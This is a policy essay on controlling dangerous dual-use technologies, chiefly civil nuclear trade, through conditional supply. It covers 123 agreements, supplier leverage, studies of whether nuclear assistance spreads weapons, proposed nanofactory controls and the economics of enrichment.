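# Controlling dangerous technologies through regulated trade

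## What it means to control a technology through its trade

Dual-use technologies have both civilian uses and harmful or military ones. A power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and a company that prints DNA for vaccine research could print the genes of a virus. Governments have long worried about the proliferation of such technologies, meaning the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. A government can ban the technology, keep it secret, leave the trade free, or use market control, which means letting firms sell the technology under rules about who may buy it, for what purpose and on what terms.

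In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, the law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds (2003) set out a similar range for nanotechnology, from prohibition through military secrecy and moderate regulation to laissez-faire. He thought prohibition hopeless. He argued that a narrow ban would only push the final stage of the work underground, while a broad one would also cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. His most serious objection was that a ban would have to be universal and perfect. If it stopped 99.999 percent of research but missed a few rogue states, those states would have a monopoly on the technology and everyone else would lack the means to counter it.

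That argument depends heavily on how easily the research can be hidden. Nanotechnology research needs only computers and cheap microscopes, as Reynolds pointed out, whereas nuclear weapons research needs large fuel plants that investigators can find. The case for selling a technology instead of banning it is weaker when a ban is easier to enforce. Free trade has the opposite fault from a ban, because it supplies malicious buyers along with everyone else and gives the seller no say in what happens after delivery.

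### The chain of claims

The theory of market control comes down to four claims.

1. People and states that want the benefits of a technology will get them somehow, whether from a lawful seller, a smuggler or their own laboratories.
2. A buyer with a lawful supply has less reason to develop the technology independently or to turn to a black market.
3. The seller can attach conditions of supply, which are promises the buyer makes about use, inspection or resale.
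4. A buyer who depends on the seller will keep those promises.

Whether demand will find a supply depends on how easy it is to smuggle the technology, copy it or produce it at home. Where all three are hard, a government can simply refuse to sell. Whether lawful supply weakens the motive to build depends on the supply's price and reliability. The same question underlies the dispute about selling AI chips to a rival power.

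A seller's power to impose conditions depends on its bargaining position. A buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can try another, so suppliers may need a cartel, a group of supplier states that agree on what they will sell and on what terms. Firms can also set rules for themselves, such as customer screening, in which a seller checks who is buying, what they have ordered and why. A seller can also use black-box supply, selling the use or output of a machine while keeping its design and manufacture from the buyer.

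Finally, obedience depends on leverage, the power to change a buyer's conduct by threatening to withhold something hard to replace. American officials understood this early, as shown by two government papers that the political scientist Miller quotes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). In 1957 the National Security Council expected American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology to make other countries more willing to accept inspection. A 1974 study listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to keep influence over foreign programmes.

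A seller that controls a technology through trade has to make supply look reliable enough that buyers don't start building at home, but revocable enough that they fear breaking their promises. These aims are in tension, because a seller that uses its leverage often, or for purposes the buyer never agreed to, gives every other customer a reason to become independent.

Trade can also increase the buyer's capability. Miller describes the usual worry that civilian nuclear programmes train physicists and engineers, create a bureaucracy that may later lobby for a bomb, and give a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment. Market control works only if the restraint it produces outweighs the capability it transfers, which is an empirical question.

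### Nuclear fuel and bomb material

Civil nuclear trade has the longest record of market control. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Light water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, usually run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90 percent. The same machines can make both, and a plant that has enriched uranium to reactor grade has already done well over half of the separation work needed for weapons grade.

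Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. It forms inside a reactor's fuel as the reactor runs, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium for use in new fuel or a bomb. Reactors moderated by graphite or heavy water suit a bomb-maker best, though Miller notes that light water reactors also produce plutonium usable in weapons.

The owner of a power reactor running on imported fuel still needs enrichment or reprocessing to make a bomb, and these are the sensitive part of the trade. Miller observes that both are hard to justify economically for a country with a small nuclear programme, so an order for either draws suspicion. A country without enrichment has to import fuel for its light water reactors. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made that fuel, while thirty-one had working nuclear power programmes.

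Safeguards are the accounting and inspection, mainly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. By counting and measuring the material, inspectors can make it likely that others will notice if a government takes it, but they cannot physically prevent this. Safeguards also do not remove the skills needed to build a weapon. A country can therefore become a hedger, a state that could build a weapon quickly but has not done so, without breaking any promise.

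### From the 1946 Act to Atoms for Peace

The United States at first controlled atomic energy through secrecy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant able to make it in bomb quantities. The Act made it a crime for private persons to export such material or to take part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad, and it barred the Commission from supplying any to foreign governments. It also barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

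The same Act shut out other countries but set up a system of conditional supply for Americans. The Commission was to distribute fissionable material to researchers and licensed users, in amounts too small for a bomb, and to take it back from anyone who used it for an undeclared purpose. Licensees had to meet safety standards and share technical data.

Secrecy did not preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In October 1951 Congress first loosened its own restrictions with *Public Law 235*, which created a way to share certain restricted data with other nations. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower (1953), in the *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations, conceded that the American monopoly had ended several years before, and predicted that the knowledge several nations now held would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". Eisenhower,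 whose government had tried hardest to prevent that spread, was stating the theory's opening claim.

Eisenhower's remedy was an international agency that would work like a bank. The nuclear powers would deposit uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles, and the agency would guard it and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity in "power-starved areas". He said the plan could start without the quarrels that came with any attempt at complete worldwide inspection. In the speech, he said very little about what recipients would have to promise.

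In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress allowed American firms to export reactors, with a licence, to countries that had signed an agreement for cooperation. Section 123 required the buyer to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed safeguards and would not use transferred material for atomic weapons, research on them or any other military purpose. The buyer also had to guarantee that it would not pass material or restricted data to unauthorised persons or beyond its own jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed. The President had to find in writing that the deal would promote American security and carry no unreasonable risk, and the agreement then went before a congressional committee for thirty days.

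In *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (2002), the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix points out that a soldier who offers secrets to a rival army is probably committing treason, while a company that offers secrets to a competitor may be opening talks on a licence. Between 1946 and 1954, Congress stopped treating much of the country's nuclear knowledge like an army's secrets and began treating it like a company's.

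The 1954 Act guarded weapons more closely than the materials needed to make them, which is striking in hindsight. It kept the design and manufacture of weapons secret, but it let the government share data on producing enriched uranium and plutonium with countries that had signed an agreement, and the licensing rules covered the export of plants for making them. Section 123 named no penalty for a buyer that broke its promise, so the main deterrent was the chance that supplies would stop. The section is still in the Act as amended to July 2024, followed by later sections on export licensing and export criteria.

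### Selling the restricted machine

A purer form of the theory concerns a machine that nobody has built. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) considers the nanofactory, a device about the size of a microwave oven that would assemble products from molecules, including copies of itself. Phoenix and Treder, who worked together at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wanted almost everyone to have a nanofactory, even though an unrestricted one could make weapons as easily as household goods.

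They argue that if a government held the technology back, the unmet demand would "virtually guarantee an uncontrollable black market". A second, independent development project would be both much easier than the first and much more dangerous. The first nanofactory should therefore be widely released, to weaken anyone's reason for starting a second project. The release is tolerable because owners get the products without unrestricted power to manufacture. The machine will build only designs that carry a valid cryptographic signature from a central library, and it needs a central controller's permission each time. It reports attempts to open it, and the controller can disable it remotely if someone finds a flaw. Designers could still invent freely with ready-made blocks about a thousand atoms on a side, which are too coarse for building a new nanofactory.

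This is the most complete form of black-box supply, and the opposite of an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It is also brittle. Phoenix and Treder thought the controls could be made "virtually unbreakable", but conceded that anyone who broke them could build an unrestricted factory and hand out copies. They also conceded that approving products would depend on human institutions, and that approving too few would bring back the black market the regime was meant to prevent.

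A harder problem is who would run the single authority the scheme needs, whose terms no buyer could escape. Treder, writing in 2006, also wanted to prevent any single nation, bloc or multinational company from monopolising the technology. According to a 2003 release on Nanotechnology Now, the pair proposed a new international administration because they believed no existing body could manage the technology. The scheme therefore depends heavily on an institution that nobody has created. Nuclear suppliers faced a milder version of this problem, since they were separate sellers who had to act as one.

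### Custom, code and law

A market norm is a rule of conduct that sellers follow and expect other sellers to follow. Market norms vary in strength and can rest on custom, a written code or law.

Custom is the weakest form of control, and it restrains a seller less as the profit from a forbidden sale grows. *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (Phoenix, 2002) lists honesty and respect for contracts among the habits of commerce, and a firm that breaks them loses business. But firms may not use force, so they need the state to stop a determined cheat. Phoenix also doubted that commerce should decide such matters alone, because companies plan over a few years and tend to ignore harms that have no price.

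A written code sets out what sellers expect of one another, so breaches are easier to spot and complain about. The best-known example is the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. A law adds the threat of punishment. Under the 1954 Act, exporting a reactor without a licence is illegal even if the exporter's competitors do not object. But a statute binds only one country's sellers, so a foreign firm can take an order that an American firm must refuse. A looser code that covers every important supplier may therefore restrain a buyer more than a strict law that covers only one country's suppliers.

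### What counts as success

The fair test of regulated trade is whether a dangerous capability spreads more slowly, or to fewer recipients, than it would have under a ban or free trade. No export rule has kept a useful technology from everyone its drafters feared, and every policy, including a ban, would fail a test that required this.

Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer states than was once feared. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, cites President Kennedy's forecast that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave up its arsenal. The difference between the forecast and the outcome is weak evidence that trade rules worked, because the forecast may have been too high and there were other restraints, including the 1968 non-proliferation treaty. Vermeer concludes that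 Atoms for Peace itself probably sped up proliferation but also led to much of the present system for containing it. Any judgment of success also depends on whether one counts the few states that have acquired weapons or the dozens that have gained the ability to make them.

Slowing the spread of a dangerous technology is useful if people use the time to prepare. The Foresight Institute, in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, assumes that someone will eventually escape any regulation of molecular manufacturing, and hopes that several decades of peaceful development will have produced defences by then. Each new state that wants nuclear weapons has to build its own plants, so every year of delay and every state that abstains helps limit their spread. A lapse in control would be more serious with a machine that copies itself. Phoenix and Treder cite an estimate that a tabletop nanofactory could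 duplicate itself in an hour. At that rate, given enough raw material, one unrestricted machine would become more than sixteen million in a day.

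## Supplying a technology on condition of restraint

Nuclear power plants run for forty or fifty years, and over that time most owners need outside help with fuel, repairs and waste. The buyer of a plant therefore usually depends on the supplier for longer than either government stays in office. Suppliers have used this dependence to hold buyers to promises about weapons. This has worked with some buyers but not others, and a fairly simple calculation explains much of the difference.

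### From the sale to the threatened cut-off

Before construction starts, the two governments negotiate a cooperation agreement. The seller is well placed to insist on inspection and peaceful use at this stage, because the buyer doesn't have the plant yet. Few countries can pay for a reactor out of ordinary revenue, so the buyer usually needs a loan as well. When Belarus ordered its first nuclear plant from Russia in 2011, Russia extended $10 billion in credit, and the Russian state company Rosatom began building the following year. Russia also increased its military presence near the site. A seller that lends this much can ask for concessions that have little to do with electricity.

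Once the plant is running, the buyer depends on deliveries. A light water reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, usually from abroad. Firms from only five countries (the United States, China, France, Russia and South Korea) design and build most of the world's power reactors, as Miller points out, so buyers also have few suppliers for parts and specialist repairs. Russia ties its customers even more closely by taking back the spent fuel from reactors it sells, which removes the plutonium it contains from the buyer's country.

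The trade also makes the buyer easier to watch. Intelligence agencies can follow its regular purchases from foreign firms, and sometimes infiltrate them. The agencies also know where the reactors and research centres are and who works there. Inspectors visit the main sites because the non-proliferation treaty or the supplier requires it. In the 1970s the United States objected to sales of enrichment or reprocessing equipment to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that in each case it blocked at least part of the deal or obtained stronger safeguards.

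If the buyer diverts material or starts a weapons programme, the supplier can stop deliveries, and a buyer with no other source will eventually have to shut its reactors down. But the supplier also loses the sales, possibly the money it lent the buyer, and much of its ability to see what the buyer is doing. Suppliers would therefore much rather threaten a cut-off than carry one out, and buyers know this.

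### A test of leverage

A buyer has reason to keep its promises while

p × L > G

where p is the chance that breaking them leads to a cut-off, L is the loss from a cut-off after allowing for the best replacement supplier, and G is the gain from breaking them. For a nuclear buyer G is mostly a matter of security, which nobody can price properly. The dollar figures below are purely illustrative.

Suppose a country values a weapons programme at $3 billion, but pursuing it would breach the conditions on its fuel supply. A breach has a 50 percent chance of ending the supply, which would cost the country $10 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the country keeps to the conditions. Now suppose a second supplier will sell the same fuel without the conditions. Losing the first supplier would then cost only about $2 billion, in delays and higher prices during the switch. The expected loss falls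 to about $1 billion, which is less than the value of the programme, so the threat no longer deters a breach.

| Illustrative case | p | L ($bn) | p × L ($bn) | G ($bn) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 3 | Keeps its promises |
| A second supplier sells without conditions | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Breaks them |
| The second supplier joins the cut-off half the time | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Undecided |

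In the second case the first supplier cannot restore restraint on its own. Even if it caught every breach and always acted, the buyer would lose $2 billion and gain $3 billion. Restraint now depends on whether the second supplier joins the cut-off, which is the basic argument for a supplier cartel. If q is the chance that it joins, then L = 10q + 2(1 − q), and the buyer keeps its promises only when q is above one half.

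The term p is the chance that someone notices a breach and the supplier then acts on it. If each step has a 70 percent chance, p is only 49 percent. A supplier has no leverage if it detects every breach but values the buyer's friendship too much to act.

The formula also assumes that a buyer who behaves well keeps its supplies. If an honest buyer faces a 30 percent chance of a cut-off because of an unrelated quarrel, then cheating adds only 20 percentage points to the risk. In the first case above, the expected loss from cheating would fall from $5 billion to $2 billion, and the buyer would cheat. This is a problem for the United States. According to a 2024 paper from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, other governments now see it as a less trustworthy partner in non-proliferation bargains because of the cases of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine.

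A supplier's leverage over the buyer changes over the life of a nuclear programme. It is small while the plant is only planned, grows large once the national grid relies on it, and shrinks again if the country learns to make its own fuel. Domestic enrichment therefore weakens the supplier's leverage and also brings the buyer closer to a bomb, which is why most of the hard bargaining in nuclear trade is about enrichment.

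### What a 123 agreement contains

American nuclear exports depend on agreements under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which people in the trade call "123 agreements". The 1954 version mainly required guarantees. Congress tightened it in 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device made using a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water.

Since then, a buyer without nuclear weapons has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those that American firms had no part in. Safeguards on American supplies continue as long as the supplies remain in the buyer's country, even if the agreement lapses. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied. This clause gives the United States clear legal grounds for ending the trade, though a government close to building a bomb seems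 unlikely to return a reactor.

The most important terms are the consent rights. A buyer may not enrich or reprocess American-supplied material, or pass it to a third country, without American approval. These rights extend to plutonium that forms when American fuel runs in another country's reactor, or foreign fuel in an American-supplied reactor. The United States can consent case by case, or in advance for a whole programme, as it did for Japanese reprocessing in a 1988 agreement.

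A consent right does not stop a country from mining its own uranium and enriching it in centrifuges of its own design. The United States has therefore asked some buyers to renounce enrichment and reprocessing on their territory, whatever the origin of the material, a pledge known as the "gold standard."

Congress reviews each agreement before it takes effect. The President submits the text with an assessment of the proliferation risks, and an ordinary agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless both houses pass a resolution against it. The President can veto that resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to stop an agreement.

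### How the threat worked in the 1970s

South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest successes. Both had started weapons programmes shortly before they began building power reactors. The reactors became a weakness rather than the cover for weapons work that one might expect.

Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and planned to escape this dependence with reactors running on American fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss how to answer American demands about the nuclear programme. According to a history that Miller quotes, most said Taiwan had to accept the demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Few records show officials weighing a supplier's leverage so openly.

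South Korea was in a similar position after the 1973 oil crisis, and it needed American equipment and fuel for its first nuclear plant. Canada, the obvious alternative supplier, joined the pressure by threatening to withhold power reactors unless Seoul gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant. In the test's terms, q was high and L stayed large. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, although Taiwan later resumed some work and the United States had to stop it again in 1988.

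It is difficult to say how much of the credit belongs to nuclear trade, because Washington also threatened to withdraw its military protection and aid, and Miller accepts that these threats played a key role. A government that relies on American troops may well give way regardless of any threat to its fuel supply. Miller uses the two cases only to check that the mechanism is plausible, since friendly governments are the easiest to influence.

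Sweden is a more surprising case because its government designed its civil nuclear programme in the late 1940s to produce mainly electricity but also plutonium for a bomb. By the early 1960s, Swedish reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. A reprocessing plant would not have made economic sense until 1975. In 1963, Swedish energy officials concluded that light water reactors were a better investment, since they could use enriched American fuel, which the US government deliberately kept cheap. That choice brought American inspections and lower-quality plutonium. Sweden had other reasons for giving up the bomb, but a series of sensible commercial decisions had made the military option much more expensive.

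A nuclear power programme can also create a domestic lobby for restraint. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, officials in the Japanese nuclear industry opposed even discussing a Japanese weapon, because it might harm their plans to reprocess spent fuel. The industry did not lobby for a bomb because it had too much foreign trade to lose.

France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes, and the leverage test helps to explain each case. French officials chose a type of reactor that could produce weapons plutonium without foreign supplies, so L was small, and the United States made no threats. South Africa did face sanctions, but its leaders believed that these were partly a response to apartheid and would continue whatever they did about the bomb, so they expected to gain nothing by stopping. In India and Pakistan, better monitoring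 would not have helped, because American intelligence mostly judged the programmes correctly or overestimated them. Washington imposed sanctions on both countries in the late 1970s but later waived them because it had other geopolitical priorities.

### Whether nuclear trade spreads weapons

Cases like these cannot settle whether nuclear trade restrains weapons programs more often than it enables them. Two political scientists studied this question using data on many countries over half a century, and they reached different conclusions.

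Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

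Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, estimates the size of the effect. Its data cover each country in each year from 1950 to 2000 and include a running total of the agreements that entitled the country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. The model estimates how each factor changes a country's hazard, which is the chance that it starts a weapons programme in a given year if it has not already done so. Fuhrmann controlled for wealth, industrial capacity, military disputes, alliances, democracy and trade.

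Each additional agreement raised the hazard of starting a programme by 11 or 12 percent, depending on which list of programme dates Fuhrmann used, and the hazard of acquiring a weapon by 12 or 8 percent. Having a long-term rival raised the hazard of starting a programme far more, by 868 percent on the first list. But countries can accumulate agreements, as Argentina did, going from 15 in 1968 to 23 in 1978, the year that list gives for the start of its military programme. Fuhrmann says this increase raised the hazard by 88 percent, which is eight times 11. In this kind of model the increases compound, so the figure should be closer to 130 percent.

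A government that already wants a bomb may seek nuclear help, so Fuhrmann estimated the influence in both directions together and found that agreements still made weapons programmes more likely. The dissertation also shows that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced the bomb were less likely to, which suggests that suppliers were not rewarding restraint. Fuhrmann argues that suppliers used nuclear trade to strengthen their allies and to help the enemies of their enemies. Suppliers with those aims will be slow to cut off a buyer.

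Miller asked, more narrowly, whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek weapons more often than countries that don't. Twenty-eight countries with nuclear energy programmes never pursued a bomb between 1945 and 2009. Only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began an energy programme before a weapons programme, and only Argentina had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began.

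Miller's main comparison covered about 6,200 country-years from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor in operation started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17 percent a year, against 0.25 percent for those without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher rate, 0.51 percent against 0.20 percent. Miller then ran nine regressions, using three measures of an energy programme and three sets of controls. Seven of the nine found a lower risk for countries with energy programmes and two found a higher risk, but none of the effects was statistically significant. In one of the two that found a higher risk, which controlled for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

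These results rest on very few events. The percentages imply that countries with reactors built or under way started about four weapons programmes, and that the rest started about eleven. Dropping Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, noticeably weakens the result least favourable to Miller's argument. Miller acknowledges that with so few cases the study could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. The study is good evidence against the idea that power reactors regularly lead to bombs, but it cannot show that they have no effect.

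The figures on acquisition rest on even fewer cases. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside an energy programme have obtained them, compared with three of the eight that sought weapons without one. If North Korea is counted in the first group, because an international consortium briefly worked on a reactor there, the first rate rises from about 44 to 50 percent and the second falls from about 38 to 29 percent.

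### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counted. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which led to nothing larger than a training course or a research reactor. The dissertation lists 63 agreements for Luxembourg, which has never had a nuclear power plant, compared with 49 for South Korea. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began construction. Miller counted reactors that were being built or operated.

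Under the leverage test, both findings could be right. Training and research reactors make a bomb easier to build, and losing them does the buyer little harm, so G rises while L stays small. A power programme also raises G, but it raises L too, because it gives the country an expensive asset that foreigners can shut down. Miller similarly argues that crippling an energy programme hurts far more than tearing up a cooperation agreement. If this is correct, the most dangerous customer is a country that has received the training but does not yet depend on the electricity.

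Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings still conflict in part. When Fuhrmann later separated agreements by type, he found that countries with nuclear power agreements were also more likely to seek weapons. Miller replies that many of these countries never built a reactor. Neither study can remove the selection problem that suppliers may refuse reactors to the countries they trust least, which would make reactors look safer than they are. Miller found only one country where outsiders prevented construction, Libya, and it already had a weapons programme.

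Miller explains the weak link by arguing that energy programmes make detection more likely and sanctions more painful. To test the claim about detection, Miller examined sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time when the country had an energy programme and 52 percent of the time when it didn't. But they overestimated it 48 percent of the time when the country had an energy programme and only 15 percent when it didn't. That leaves nearly the same share of accurate assessments, about 37 percent with an energy programme and 33 percent without. Energy programmes seem to have made American analysts more suspicious but not much better informed. Suspicion may be enough for deterrence, since a state that fears it has a reason to show restraint, but it also means that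 innocent buyers will sometimes be accused.

The second part of the explanation also has some support. Among countries seeking weapons, those with an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for those without one. Sanctions by the United States alone have a poor record of ending weapons programmes already under way. They probably do more to slow programmes and discourage governments from starting them.

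Suppliers have this kind of leverage only over states that buy from them. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could find no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq's chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended on getting a large reactor from abroad. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the work. A government that badly wants a bomb and understands how suppliers use their leverage has good reason to avoid the civil market.

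Even where leverage works, it often produces hedgers, states that can make the material for nuclear weapons but have not built any. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. According to Miller, Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden would arguably have nuclear weapons today if not for timely intelligence and the threat or use of American sanctions. A hedger cannot start a nuclear war, but it may build weapons if its alliances or neighbours change.

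### The decline of the American share

Almost all the evidence for leverage comes from a period when the United States was a dominant supplier. It led the market in the 1960s, but the Soviet Union caught up over the following two decades and sold enriched fuel to American allies. American firms supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors on which work began between 2000 and the early 2020s, while Russian and Chinese firms supplied 19. American companies left commercial enrichment in 2013, and Westinghouse, the country's best-known reactor builder, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. A year later, Russia's Rosatom had orders worth $134 billion, including 22 reactors in nine countries, and Westinghouse had no reactor orders.

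One explanation is that an authoritarian government can support its nuclear industry more easily. It can lend cheaply to foreign buyers, absorb the losses on a bad project and keep factories open when orders stop, without having to persuade voters or a legislature. Russia also had more reason to compete for influence after the Cold War than the United States did. This is probably partly right, though France and South Korea, both democracies, have also exported reactors.

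American leverage has weakened in the way the second row of the table describes. A buyer that can get a reactor, a loan and forty years of fuel from Russia loses much less when the United States withdraws from a deal. The Ifri paper also concludes that the United States is less able to use nuclear assistance as leverage because its market position has declined.

A country that buys from Rosatom depends on Russia about as heavily as Taiwan once depended on the United States. This gives Russia leverage, and the outcome depends on what Russia asks for. When Miller wrote in 2017, Russia had no recent history of exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology, and it had supported the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Miller worried, however, that worsening relations with Washington were making Russia less interested in non-proliferation. China's record was poorer, since it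 had given Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs in the early 1980s. China later joined the non-proliferation treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group and made fewer exports of this kind, but it continued its nuclear trade with Pakistan.

The United States can also withhold other things, including access to its banks and markets, military aid and protection. It brought Iran to the 2015 agreement with economic sanctions that went far beyond nuclear trade, and it pressed other countries to join them. Miller thinks Washington could use such tools to replace its lost leverage as a nuclear supplier, but does not regard this as guaranteed. They are also less targeted than a threat to stop fuel deliveries, which is based on a contract the buyer signed. Shutting a country out of the dollar system costs both sides a great deal and usually needs allies to work.

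### Enrichment by America's partners

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 123 agreement with the United States, the first gold-standard agreement. Taiwan later accepted the same terms. The UAE bought its four reactors from South Korea. An American agreement can therefore shape a programme even when an American firm doesn't win the main contract, partly because South Korean reactors contain American technology.

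Few other buyers have wanted to follow. Miller argued in 2017 that the United States should stop demanding the gold standard, because customers could go to Russia, which did not ask for it. In Miller's view, every lost sale would further reduce American leverage, and Washington could discourage enrichment more quietly through diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. The argument is reasonable as long as Washington keeps up that quiet opposition.

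American policy has since moved further. In *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (2026), Mintz and Sharp describe an executive order of May 2025 that called for at least 19 new 123 agreements by the end of 2028, in addition to the 26 in force. They worry that American negotiators will relax their position on enrichment to meet the deadline. After President Trump met President Lee Jae Myung on 29 October 2025, the White House stated that the United States now supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, whose nuclear supplies Washington had threatened to cut off half a century earlier over a reprocessing plant.

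South Korea is now a rich ally with a large reactor fleet, and it has a much better commercial case for making its own fuel than it had in 1975. But the leverage test applies to allies too. Once South Korea can enrich uranium for its own reactors, threatening to cut off its fuel will be much less effective. A later American government could not easily regain the leverage that this one gave up.

Saudi Arabia is a harder case because it has no power reactors yet. Earlier US administrations failed to conclude an agreement with Riyadh, partly because the Saudis insisted on domestic enrichment. On 22 July 2026, the US Energy Department announced that the two governments had reached one. De Guzman (2026) reported in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* that the agreement could open the way to enrichment in the kingdom. Critics fear that it will start a nuclear arms race in the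 Middle East.

*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, sets out the terms. Enrichment would depend on the results of a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. Under most American agreements, the buyer is expected to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Saudi Arabia instead negotiated a bilateral safeguards arrangement that covers only the installations under the agreement. Saudi facilities built outside the agreement would not be subject to these extra checks, so a breach would be harder to detect in the places where it is most likely.

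In return, the United States gets a 30-year role in the Saudi programme, business for its firms and more influence than it would have if Saudi Arabia bought elsewhere. Supporters of the deal can fairly argue that refusing would not have ended Saudi interest in enrichment. The joint study also delays the decision, and by the time it ends Saudi Arabia may have more to lose from a quarrel with its supplier.

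Trump then insisted that the agreement would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. The text of the agreement contains no such condition. If Saudi Arabia can lose its supplies over its policy towards Israel, even while it limits its nuclear programme as agreed, then nuclear restraint gives it less security of supply.

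The agreement went to Congress over the summer, and two committees had 90 days to review it after the recess (Parks, 2026, *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*). AGSI expects it to enter into force in December 2026, although the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still make it difficult to carry out.

Mintz and Sharp see a contradiction between these deals and the administration's policy on Iran, where it has insisted on zero enrichment and shown it is ready to use force. A market norm is easier to defend when it applies to a technology regardless of the buyer, although a government may trust some countries more than others. Other buyers will now ask whether they are among the trusted countries, and the UAE has a particular reason to ask. In a minute attached to their 2009 agreement, the United States promised the UAE terms no less favourable than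 those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If Saudi Arabia receives better terms, the UAE can request talks on amending its own agreement, including the clause in which it gave up enrichment.

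## Cheap and reliable supply as a reason not to build one's own

A customer that can enrich its own uranium no longer has to fear being cut off, so suppliers want to keep customers from building enrichment plants. They can threaten them, or sell enrichment so cheaply and reliably that a new plant looks like a waste of money. Phoenix and Treder relied on the second approach when they proposed releasing the nanofactory widely, and supporters of selling AI chips to China rely on it now.

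Utilities buy enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. A buyer gains by building its own plant only if

c < m + s

where c is the plant's cost per SWU, m is the market price, and s is the extra amount per SWU the buyer would pay for a supply that it controls. Suppliers can discourage building by lowering the price. They can also reduce s, which falls as buyers come to trust them.

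### The bill for one reactor

The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel estimated in *National Fuel Stockpiles* (Arms Control Today, 2008) that a 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of enriched fuel a year, and that each kilogram takes about seven separative work units (SWU) to produce. The reactor therefore needs about 140,000 SWU a year. American utilities paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). At that price, the reactor's enrichment costs about $15.2 million a year.

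Brazil has published the costs of its small national enrichment plant. Von Hippel cites an estimate of $147 per SWU once the plant reached its planned capacity, enough to supply about one and a half large reactors. Adjusted for inflation since 2008, that would be roughly $220.

| Source of enrichment | Cost per SWU | Yearly cost for one reactor | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| World market, 2025 | $108.70 | $15.2m | none |
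| Brazil's plant, 2008 estimate | $147 | $20.6m | $5.4m |
| The same estimate in 2025 money | about $220 | about $31m | about $16m |

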